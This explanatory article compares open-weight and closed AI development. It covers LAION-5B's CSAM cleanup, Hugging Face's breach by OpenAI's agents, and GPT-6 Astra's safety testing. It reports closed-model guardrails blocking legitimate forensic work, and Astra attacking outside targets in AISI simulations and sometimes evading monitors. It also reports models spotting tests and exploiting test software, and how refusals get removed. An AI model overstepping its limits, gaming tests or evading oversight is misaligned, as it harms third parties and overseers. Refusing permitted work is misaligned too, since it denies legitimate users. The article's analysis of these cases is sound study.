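# Open-source AI development and whether community projects can match the safety work of large labs

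## What do "open-source", "community" and "safety diligence" mean here?

Open-source AI development means building AI models in the open and releasing them so that others can download, run and alter them. Most of these are language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Amazon and Google release such models, as do university departments and hobbyists. The companies with the most capable models, however, mostly keep them on their own servers, sell access to them, and employ people to test them and watch for abuse. People disagree about whether developers outside those companies can take as much care over safety. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using "open", "community" and "safety" to mean several different things.

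### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that expresses its strength, and a large model has many billions of weights. During training, the network makes a prediction about a piece of text, and an algorithm works out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error. It adjusts all the weights slightly, then the process repeats with the next piece of text. Training produces a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has that file, a little code to run it and enough hardware has the model as fully as its developer does.

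The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with more than 100 expert contributors, describes the usual steps in developing a model. Developers first collect and clean the data, and can remove text that contains dangerous knowledge. They then pretrain the network on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but simply continues whatever text it receives, even instructions for making nerve gas.

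Post-training turns the base model into something like an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then reward or penalise its own attempts. Refusal training is part of this stage. Developers collect requests that the model should turn down, pair them with refusals, and train the model until it declines similar requests, including new ones. This changes how the model uses its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

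Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it during post-training, and outsiders use it to adapt a model to a minority language or legal drafting, or to train away its refusals. It costs very little compared with pretraining. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model.

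Most commercial products add filters, which are separate programs that read the request or the answer and block harmful ones. Unlike the model's tendency to refuse, a filter isn't part of the weights, so someone who runs the model at home can leave it out.

### Three degrees of openness

A closed model is one that people can use only through a service its developer runs. A current example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had the top score among publicly available closed models in the 3 December 2026 comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds everything else. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, led that category in the same comparison. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training recipe, so outsiders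 can inspect what went into it and, if they have the money, rebuild it. Apertus, developed by a group of Swiss public institutions, is fully open.

The phrase "open source" does not distinguish between these. In software it means source code that anyone can read, under a licence that puts few conditions on reuse. A model's closest equivalent to source code is arguably its data and training code, which most releases leave out. Meta's Llama models are the standard example. People routinely call them open source, but Bengio and colleagues note that they come under a restrictive licence and without training code, so they do not normally qualify. Press usage is looser. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* uses "open source" to mean that the source code is public, and counts Kimi as both open-weight and open source. A definition that also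 required the training data would be much harder to meet.

These three categories can be divided further. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its own service without giving them the weights. The BigScience research collaboration released BLOOM in 2022 with its weights, data and code, but under a licence that restricts use. Licences matter to a business with lawyers, but the model runs just as well for someone who ignores them. The risk of misuse therefore depends mainly on whether people can download the weights. Publishing the data and training recipe matters much more for outside scrutiny.

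### Who publishes weights

Four rather different groups do.

Large companies often release some models and keep their best ones closed. Google publishes the Gemma models and sells access to Gemini. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, but it offers GPT-5 only through its service. Amazon, Meta and Alibaba follow the same practice.

Companies that are small only compared with Google or Amazon, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French firm Mistral, have built much of their reputation on open-weight models.

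Another group of models comes from non-profits, universities and public institutes. Besides Apertus, it includes OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, and the older Falcon models, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The line between this group and company models is not always clear. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, lists GLM-4.6 as joint work by the company Z.ai and Tsinghua University.

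Finally, volunteers and individuals mostly publish derivatives of models that others have released, rather than pretraining their own. They make these by fine-tuning a released model, merging it with another or removing something from it.

"Community developer" here means a non-profit, university, public institute, volunteer or other individual. Companies that release weights don't count, even if the licence is generous.

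People on both sides of the argument tend to apply evidence about one kind of developer to another, where it is much weaker. OpenAI tested adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and reported that they did not reach its high-capability thresholds. That is evidence of what a company with its own frontier models and a paid safety staff can do when it chooses to publish weights, but not that a university can do the same. Similarly, if a commercial start-up skips a test under pressure to ship, that tells us little about a public institute with no product.

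Models also differ in capability, and a missing safety test may be less worrying for a model several years behind the frontier than for one near it. With derivatives, it is also unclear whose diligence is being judged. A derivative that answers any request may be based on a model whose original developer worked hard to make it safe. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models more often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for a harm.

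Most of the strongest open-weight models come from companies. In May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. That put it ahead of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In December, Raschka ranked Moonshot first overall and Amazon's Ergo first among American releases. Headlines about "open models" catching up are therefore about models made by companies.

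### What a developer gives up on release

Releasing a model's weights differs from every other way of offering a model because nobody can recall the copies, and the developer cannot see what people do with them or stop people from changing them.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that a developer cannot recall a model once it has been released openly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for every user. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take a file down, and Bengio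 and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misusers. Removing a file does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

Developers lose oversight of an open-weight model when people run it on private hardware, because there is no account to ban. Anthropic had that oversight when it found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News attributes this in part to Claude being closed, because the requests ran through Anthropic's own system.

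Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, a middle case in which the host can monitor its own traffic. But the host may not be the model's developer (Epoch AI tested Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and GLM-4.7 through Together), and a user who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another or run the model without a host.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that releasing a model's weights permanently removes several options, including detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access and withdrawing the model. Refusal training remains, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

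These same facts are much of why users like open weights. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can withdraw or alter a model that a business depends on. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate, because the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. A developer with enough control over every copy of a model to stop a criminal could also interfere with the copy Hugging Face used.

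### How far open-weight models trail

How much this matters depends partly on how capable the models are. A model that adds nothing to what people can already do with existing tools poses little marginal risk, even if nobody can withdraw it once it is released.

The best-documented estimate, published by Epoch AI in May 2026, is an average lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest index score and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps. "Not significantly better" is a lenient standard, because the open-weight model passes if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations on resampled benchmark data. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap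 in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Newer figures do not all agree, partly because they measure different things. Raschka, using another index, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it grows by a day each day until the next open release. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's method averages over these waiting periods, while release-day figures leave them out, so headlines that use release-day figures will make open models look closer.

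Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on particular skills. AISI put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short, self-contained hacking tasks, but only a nearly seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks across a network. By October Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

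The overall figures may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI gives two reasons: open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and closed labs do not always release their best work. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that outside hosts may run open models in degraded form, which would exaggerate the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that tighter chip controls and new defences against copying from closed models could push Chinese developers up to nine months back. Gaps of four months for general ability and six or seven for cyber seem fair working estimates, though they are more likely too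 low than too high.

These lags are all for the best open-weight model, which comes from a company. A community developer's best model is at least as far behind, but these calculations do not estimate how much further.

### Care and control

Safety diligence is the work of assessing, reducing, monitoring and reporting a model's risks, before and after release. At a large lab, it includes tests for dangerous capabilities, filters on a live service, staff who deal with abuse, and published reports of the results. A developer that releases a model's weights can assess the model and report on it just as thoroughly, but it can reduce risks only through what it builds into the weights, and it loses most of its ability to monitor them after release.

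How careful a developer is and what its care can achieve once the weights are public are separate questions that need separate evidence. OpenAI's tests on altered versions of gpt-oss are evidence about how careful OpenAI was, but they gave it no way to take the model back. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. That is evidence about how well the safeguard held, but only weak evidence about how hard DeepSeek had worked on it. A university releasing open weights could in principle do everything a large lab does before release and still have less control afterwards than a careless company with a closed model. Asking whether community projects can "match" the large labs could mean either question, and the answers may differ.

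## Why might open communities train models carefully?

The main reason to expect care from open developers is the history of open-source software. Volunteers and companies built the Linux operating system and the Apache web server in public, and much of the internet now runs on them. Strangers could read the code, report mistakes and send in corrections. People who expect the same of AI argue that outsiders can inspect an open model, that many inspectors find more faults than a few, and that developers then fix the faults and users adopt the fixes. They also argue that people who build in the open have their own reasons to be careful.

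Writers emphasize different parts of this argument. Howard (2023), who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, relies mostly on the number and variety of people examining the models. His paper, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues against proposals to license the most capable models. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, put more weight on community oversight. They think AI could repeat the success of open-source software if developers follow clear principles for responsible development.

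Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, opposes restrictions on open-weight models. Its signatories argue that a broad community can examine such models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. PPC Land counted 77 signatories in the first days, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 235 by 2 August. Nearly all are companies, but they include non-profits such as EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation. Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight Inkling models, is more cautious in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It values open weights because outsiders can inspect and revise a developer's choices, but it considers indiscriminate release unsafe.

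Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote the fullest early reply, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accept that openness had done more good than harm for most software and most AI up to then. But they expect some highly capable models to be too dangerous to release, at least at first, and they think the comparison with software fails in several ways.

### Inspecting a file of numbers

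A competent reader can usually tell what a line of source code does, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A single weight has no meaning that an inspector could check, and any behaviour worth worrying about depends on a great many weights at once. To inspect a model, people have to experiment on it by running it on many inputs, recording its internal activity, or retraining it and seeing what changes.

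Researchers can run much better experiments when they have a model's weights. Eiras and colleagues point out that closed services often hide even basic outputs, such as the probability a model gives to each possible next word. Thinking Machines credits open weights with much of what researchers know about refusals. Researchers found, for instance, that a model's tendency to refuse can depend on a single direction, or pattern, in its internal activity, and that removing it stops the model from refusing. They also found that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Staff at a closed lab could have run the same experiments on their own models, but outsiders could not have run them through a chat window.

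So outsiders can inspect an open-weight model, but less fully than the software comparison suggests. How much they can learn about the developer's care depends on what else the developer publishes. Eiras and colleagues examined 40 influential language models released between 2019 and 2023 and graded how open each component was. The weights and the code for running the models were fairly evenly split between open and closed. The fine-tuning data and the code and data for safety evaluations were mostly closed, so outsiders usually lacked the material to check how carefully a developer had tested a model.

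Problems are easier to trace in fully open models because people can search the training data. Searching billions of documents is slow, but it can find a specific bad item to delete, which is the closest thing in AI to finding a faulty line of code.

### Many inspectors, including the wrong ones

Howard asks readers to imagine the world's leading academics in cybersecurity, biological weapons and social engineering studying AI safety with full access to powerful models and publishing what they learn. He thinks this would make people safer than leaving the work to a handful of employees at a for-profit company. The larger group would probably find more faults, because a small team shares assumptions and blind spots, and an outsider may know about a language or an illegal trade that nobody on the team has thought of.

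But few people may inspect a model even when many could. Seger and colleagues argue that research on a model's weaknesses takes much more time and resources than ordinary software review. Eiras and colleagues, who favour openness, admit that the work is too technical for most citizens. Popular models from well-known companies probably attract most of the attention. A university that releases a modest model for a minority language may get very little outside review, even if it publishes everything a reviewer would need.

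Attackers can inspect open models too. Seger and colleagues think openness has helped defenders more than attackers in traditional software. They expect the balance to shift for highly capable models, because attackers who have the weights can study possible exploits, remove the safeguards and train in new dangerous abilities. For example, research on refusals showed why they are fragile, which developers needed to know, but it also showed everyone else how to switch them off.

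Microsoft and the other signatories think wide access favours defenders, because people who face attackers with advanced AI need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the opposite seemed at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, open and closed, and to use the results to settle the matter.

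Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, and as the sole defender of a closed business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. Nvidia, a prominent signatory, sells the chips that open models run on. Amodei's narrower point, that cyber and biology are likely to differ in whether defenders gain more than attackers, seems right to both sceptics and enthusiasts. A general rule in either direction therefore needs evidence that neither the letter nor the reply supplies.

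### Getting a fix to the people who need it

Programmers can fix a mistake in open-source software by changing the faulty lines, testing that nothing else has broken, and publishing an update. To fix a model, its developer usually has to train it further, which changes many weights at once and can affect unrelated behaviour. Seger and colleagues say that fixes for models are often neither straightforward nor easy to apply.

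The distribution of fixes is harder to compare. Users of ordinary software also ignore updates, and many servers run old code with known holes, but the cause is usually neglect. A company with an insecure web server would generally like to secure it. Malicious users of a model, as Seger and colleagues point out, have every incentive to keep the faulty copy. Someone who downloaded a model to write malware, for example, doesn't want a version that refuses.

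The comparison with software therefore works quite well for some faults and badly for others. If a medical model confuses two drugs, the hospitals using it will want the correction, and a developer who publishes one promptly has done most of what is needed. If a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, a corrected version protects nobody from the people who saved the original. Microsoft and its co-signatories say in their letter that a community can improve open models over time, but they also acknowledge that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

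Open developers should arguably hold themselves to a stricter standard than closed ones, because they can't take a model's weights back after release. Seger and colleagues ask anyone considering release to assess how others might fine-tune the model for harm, as well as what it does in its original form. They also suggest widening access in stages. Thinking Machines accepts much of this. Before publishing Inkling, it trained and tested versions that complied with harmful requests, reasoning that refusals are not a durable safeguard once people have the weights. It also had four outside groups test the model. This example shows that a developer can support open weights and still be strict about releasing them, though a volunteer project might not be able to afford the same tests.

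Amodei asks for a common testing requirement for open and closed models above a certain level of capability. He speaks well of proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from academia and start-ups. Under such a rule, most community developers would face no new duty until their models became much more capable.

### Reasons to be careful

Open builders may have better motives than companies. Howard thinks that when a few firms dominate, a larger profit motive encourages them to take risks, and a university or non-profit is under less of that pressure. Eiras and colleagues believe that open scrutiny encourages a culture of contribution and accountability. People who publish under their own names presumably do not want colleagues to find anything shameful in their work. Builders also often use what they build, and a public institute that runs a model in its own offices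 will want it to be reliable.

These motives guard against some risks much better than others. People who use their own model will notice if it makes things up or handles their language badly. They are much less likely to notice that it would help a stranger make a weapon, because they never ask it to. Reputation depends on what others in the field admire, which may be size, speed or willingness to share data more than a cautious test that delayed the release by three months.

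Shared values can even make developers less careful. Seger and colleagues observe that many AI researchers value open-sourcing deeply, both professionally and personally. Someone can be committed to sharing without being particularly committed to testing. If they see every restriction as a betrayal of openness, they may resist the checks that a careful developer would want.

Howard also points out, correctly, that "most people are not Bad Guys". This increases the total benefit of releasing a model, because most people will use it to make things or to protect themselves. It is weaker evidence about severe harms, which very few people could cause. It is also a point about the people who use models, and developers can be good people and still lack the time, training or advice to make a model safe.

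Eiras and colleagues argue that open-source AI can repeat the success of open-source software only if it is developed responsibly. They do not claim that openness will produce responsible development.

### The argument from concentrated power

Howard's strongest argument for open models is about who holds power, and has little to do with careful training. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. If a government insists on such a guarantee, the public will in practice get only a narrow service, while employees of the company that runs it keep the full model. Those employees can fine-tune it, study it and use it to build better models, so their advantage grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a reason to steal the weights, bribe someone for them, or get a job at the company or its regulator.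 Howard fears that this will lead to violence and leave a few groups more powerful than any state.

Microsoft and its co-signatories make a milder version of the argument. They say a small number of closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Outsiders may be unable to tell when such a model fails or when someone breaks into it.

If this argument about dispersing power is correct, it is a good reason to publish weights, whether or not the publishers have done any safety work. A carelessly trained university model disperses power just as well as a carefully trained one. As models become more capable, the argument gets stronger, but so does the case against releasing a dangerous model. The argument doesn't establish which of these a government should give more weight, and it is no evidence of whether a particular developer has been careful.

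Howard writes that openness "is not a silver bullet" and still requires care and deep study. He concedes that an open model could never offer the same safety guarantees as an identically trained closed one, since anyone can fine-tune the open model for anything. He proposes regulating risky uses and requiring disclosure, but not restricting model development. Seger and colleagues would rather spread power by means other than openness, such as democratic oversight of AI companies' decisions, although they admit that these alternatives have shortcomings too.

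### LAION-5B: openness found the fault, late

The history of the LAION-5B dataset is a test of most of this argument. LAION, a German non-profit, released the dataset in 2022 as a list of more than 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, with their captions. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and used a model to discard pairs in which the caption did not fit the picture. It did not distribute the pictures, so people who wanted to train on them downloaded them from the original sites. Developers trained the popular image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of the collection.

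In its release post, LAION warned that the dataset was uncurated and could lead to disturbing material. It also argued that publishing it openly would let people investigate dangers that might otherwise go unnoticed.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of child sexual abuse images in their datasets on the group's public chat server as early as 2021. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some such images in online forums since April 2023. In Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, says an outsider came to his group after failing to get anyone to act. Stanford began work around September.

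Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched a LAION dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He began with the links that looked most suspicious, partly because LAION's own software had rated them as probably explicit. He submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces a picture to a kind of fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Thiel then looked for other entries whose mathematical representations were close to those of the confirmed images, which gave him hundreds of thousands more to scan. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers viewed no abuse content.

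Thiel's group found 3,226 suspected images, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the links the group checked no longer worked, so people who trained models earlier may have downloaded images that the group could not test.

Thiel told Hendrix that he could do this only because LAION had published the dataset. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but their developers had not let anyone check. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Google confirmed it had also used LAION data, for the first version of its image generator, Imagen. The case strongly supports Howard's view that outsiders can find faults in open work.

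The LAION case gives less support to the idea that open developers will be careful from the start. LAION had filtered its links with a keyword list and a classifier, but Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense. One was "underaged", a word that people who post child abuse images would hardly use. He believed that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. He told Fortune (2023) that the developers seemed to him to be AI enthusiasts without much experience of the safety measures they needed.

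The people who trained models on the data also made mistakes. Most of the abuse images Thiel found scored above 90% on LAION's measure of explicit content. A simple cut-off would have excluded them, but the first models were trained on that material anyway. Academic recognition did not expose the problem either. Hendrix recalls that the paper presenting the dataset was among the best papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences.

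LAION (2023) responded quickly once the story broke, announcing on 19 December, the day before Stanford published, that it was taking its datasets down. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, though Stanford had known for weeks or months. Security researchers normally tell the affected organisation first, so that it can act before attackers hear about the weakness. The complaint seems fair, even though people had been warning publicly since the spring.

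Repairing the dataset was awkward because, as Thiel explained, a normal public record of changes would have listed the exact links LAION had deleted, creating a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, so that anyone comparing the old and new versions would find the illegal links mixed in with far more harmless ones. It identified the illegal links using about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, along with others from Thiel. It deleted 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, and published the cleaned dataset on 30 August 2024.

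LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but that limit covers only images the child-protection groups had already catalogued. Thiel guessed that the real total could be two to five times what he found. Still, LAION did most of what the software comparison gives reason to hope for. It accepted the finding, worked with experts, published a fix that others could apply to their own copies, and told other laboratories that filters alone were not reliable enough.

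The fix came after people had trained models and shared them. By the end of 2023, Thiel thought there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of which users had adapted to produce explicit pictures. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people appeared to have used such models to make sexual images of schoolchildren. The Stanford report recommended that hosts stop distributing version 1.5 where feasible. According to PetaPixel, the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face only in the summer of 2024. The removal didn't affect copies already on people's computers.

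It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the illegal images. The Stanford report, as 404 Media quotes it, suggests that a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex, even without examples of abuse. The abuse images probably still had some influence. Cleaning the dataset would have helped more if the trainers had also kept explicit images and pictures of children apart.

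Thiel also noticed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer in some respects, but that their developers had become less open about how they trained them. If developers respond to outside scrutiny by publishing less, future researchers will have no training data to search for problems.

### Hugging Face and the models that would not help

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports a different part of the argument, that defenders need open models. Guardrails on closed models got in the way of the investigation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands and malicious code. They ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and established what the intruder had touched in hours, rather than the days such work usually takes.

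Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had already campaigned against restricting them. In its written account, the company is more restrained. It says that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advises defenders to choose and check a capable model of their own before an emergency.

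The attack also supports the signatories' warning about closed models. It happened while OpenAI (2026) was evaluating its own models, despite the company's large safety staff and complete control over the weights.

None of this shows that open developers train carefully. Z.ai is a company, not a community project, and GLM-5.2 was useful that week because it would process attack material for whoever was running it, which would also make it useful to an attacker. Closed labs could meet part of the need by vetting defenders in advance and giving them models with looser guardrails, much as Thinking Machines proposes for the early stages of a release. But Hugging Face would still have had to send its attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, to another company, whereas it could keep all of it in-house by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

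## What does safety work at large labs consist of, and how reliable is it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test their models before and after release, and do much of this testing in-house, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI has published enough about GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, for outsiders to follow one model through the whole process. Nearly all the figures come from OpenAI, so they are better evidence of what the company did than of how well it worked.

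### Deciding in advance what counts as dangerous

A large lab usually starts with a written framework that names the severe harms it will test for and the capability level at which it must add safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that can improve AI, and its two main levels are High and Critical. In biology, High is roughly the point at which a model could help a novice produce a known pathogen, and Critical the point at which it could help an expert create a new one. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. Under its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated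 AI research, and serious cases of a model acting against its developer's wishes, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's framework changed how the company developed and released Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The framework also required safeguards inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff encrypted saved copies of the model, tested its behaviour before making it available to colleagues, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop its work.

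A university could write a similar framework with few resources. Following it is harder, because someone has to test whether a model has crossed a threshold and be willing to delay a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The biology tests illustrate the labour involved. For one of them, scientists with relevant doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, with three questions on each about what had gone wrong. OpenAI had 12 other experts answer the questions. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.4%. For harder tests of biological design, OpenAI used unpublished experimental results, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. It also tested a version trained to help without refusing, because refusals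 would hide what the model could do. Astra stayed below the Critical marks on all of these tests, but the marks are provisional. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of them and admits that setting them is difficult.

Even expensive tests can go wrong. In an older biology test, the model had to pick out the working proteins from five candidates without being told how many worked. Some interim versions inferred from a label left in the test software that only one did, and OpenAI retired the test. In cybersecurity, Astra scored 100% on a public set of 41 known flaws, apparently partly because it remembered some of them from training. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws that researchers disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. It also had experts supervise the model's long attempts to break into a real browser and operating system in a laboratory, without giving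 it any ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks, which helped persuade OpenAI that the model had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI also has a record of how people use its models, which money alone won't buy. It draws many of its refusal tests from real conversations. It replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees to predict how Astra would behave as a coding assistant. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. A developer without a popular service could write imitation conversations, but would have to guess what real users try.

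### Bringing in outsiders

Several outside groups tested Astra before its release. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested its abilities in biology, and the security company Irregular tested its abilities in hacking. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's test of real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226.

Britain's AISI found a problem that one of OpenAI's own tests had not. OpenAI's test gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would cheat by attacking the surrounding test equipment. Astra never did. AISI built a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered that the environment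 might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this influenced its behaviour. Still, the two results are a good argument for having people outside a lab design some of its tests.

Outside testers often get little time, though. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. At the two highest reasoning settings, 41% and 51% of samples included remarks that the model was being tested. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

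### Refusals and filters

OpenAI's first protection against misuse of Astra was to train it to refuse disallowed requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) generated by automated attackers. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage somewhat, because the attackers had designed their prompts against earlier models.

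Astra's filters use a fast program to check whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower program rates how dangerous the answer is and can block it. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the answer if patterns there suggest that something harmful is coming. A version that SecureBio tested with safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. It failed to refuse about one in six bad requests, although some of its answers may have been of little use to an attacker.

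Labs look for weaknesses in their safeguards by paying people and running programs to attack them, which they call red-teaming. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming used 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised chip for about 23 years, not counting the computing used by the attacking programs. The attackers could see Astra's private reasoning and the rules behind the filters. They found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms then looked for more and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

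### Access, monitoring and repair

OpenAI released Astra widely but held back its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers was to get these first, followed by vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Astra completed 2.4% of one set of tasks under ordinary access and 92% under vetted access. These tasks involved showing that a flaw is real by exploiting it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release, Anthropic similarly published one model in two forms, with additional safeguards on the form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1.

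These restrictions also hinder honest users. When OpenAI tightened its default cyber limits for GPT-6.2, Astra's successor, it acknowledged that this would hamper some legitimate research (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026).

After release, OpenAI monitors the behaviour of whole accounts over time to detect misuse. Someone might split an attack into requests that look innocent separately, and a filter that checks only one conversation could miss the pattern. OpenAI can give a suspicious account a stricter version of the model, reduce its access or ban it, although a determined person may open several accounts.

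Another monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. It reads Astra's actions and the reasoning Astra writes before acting, and it can pause the work. Because the monitor runs alongside the model, Astra may do something harmful before the monitor can pause it. On some connections for software developers, the monitor cannot pause anything automatically. OpenAI also admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

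If these safeguards fail, a closed lab can still change or withdraw the model for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. OpenAI also runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate and respond to new jailbreaks, and it guards the weights against theft.

### Publishing the results

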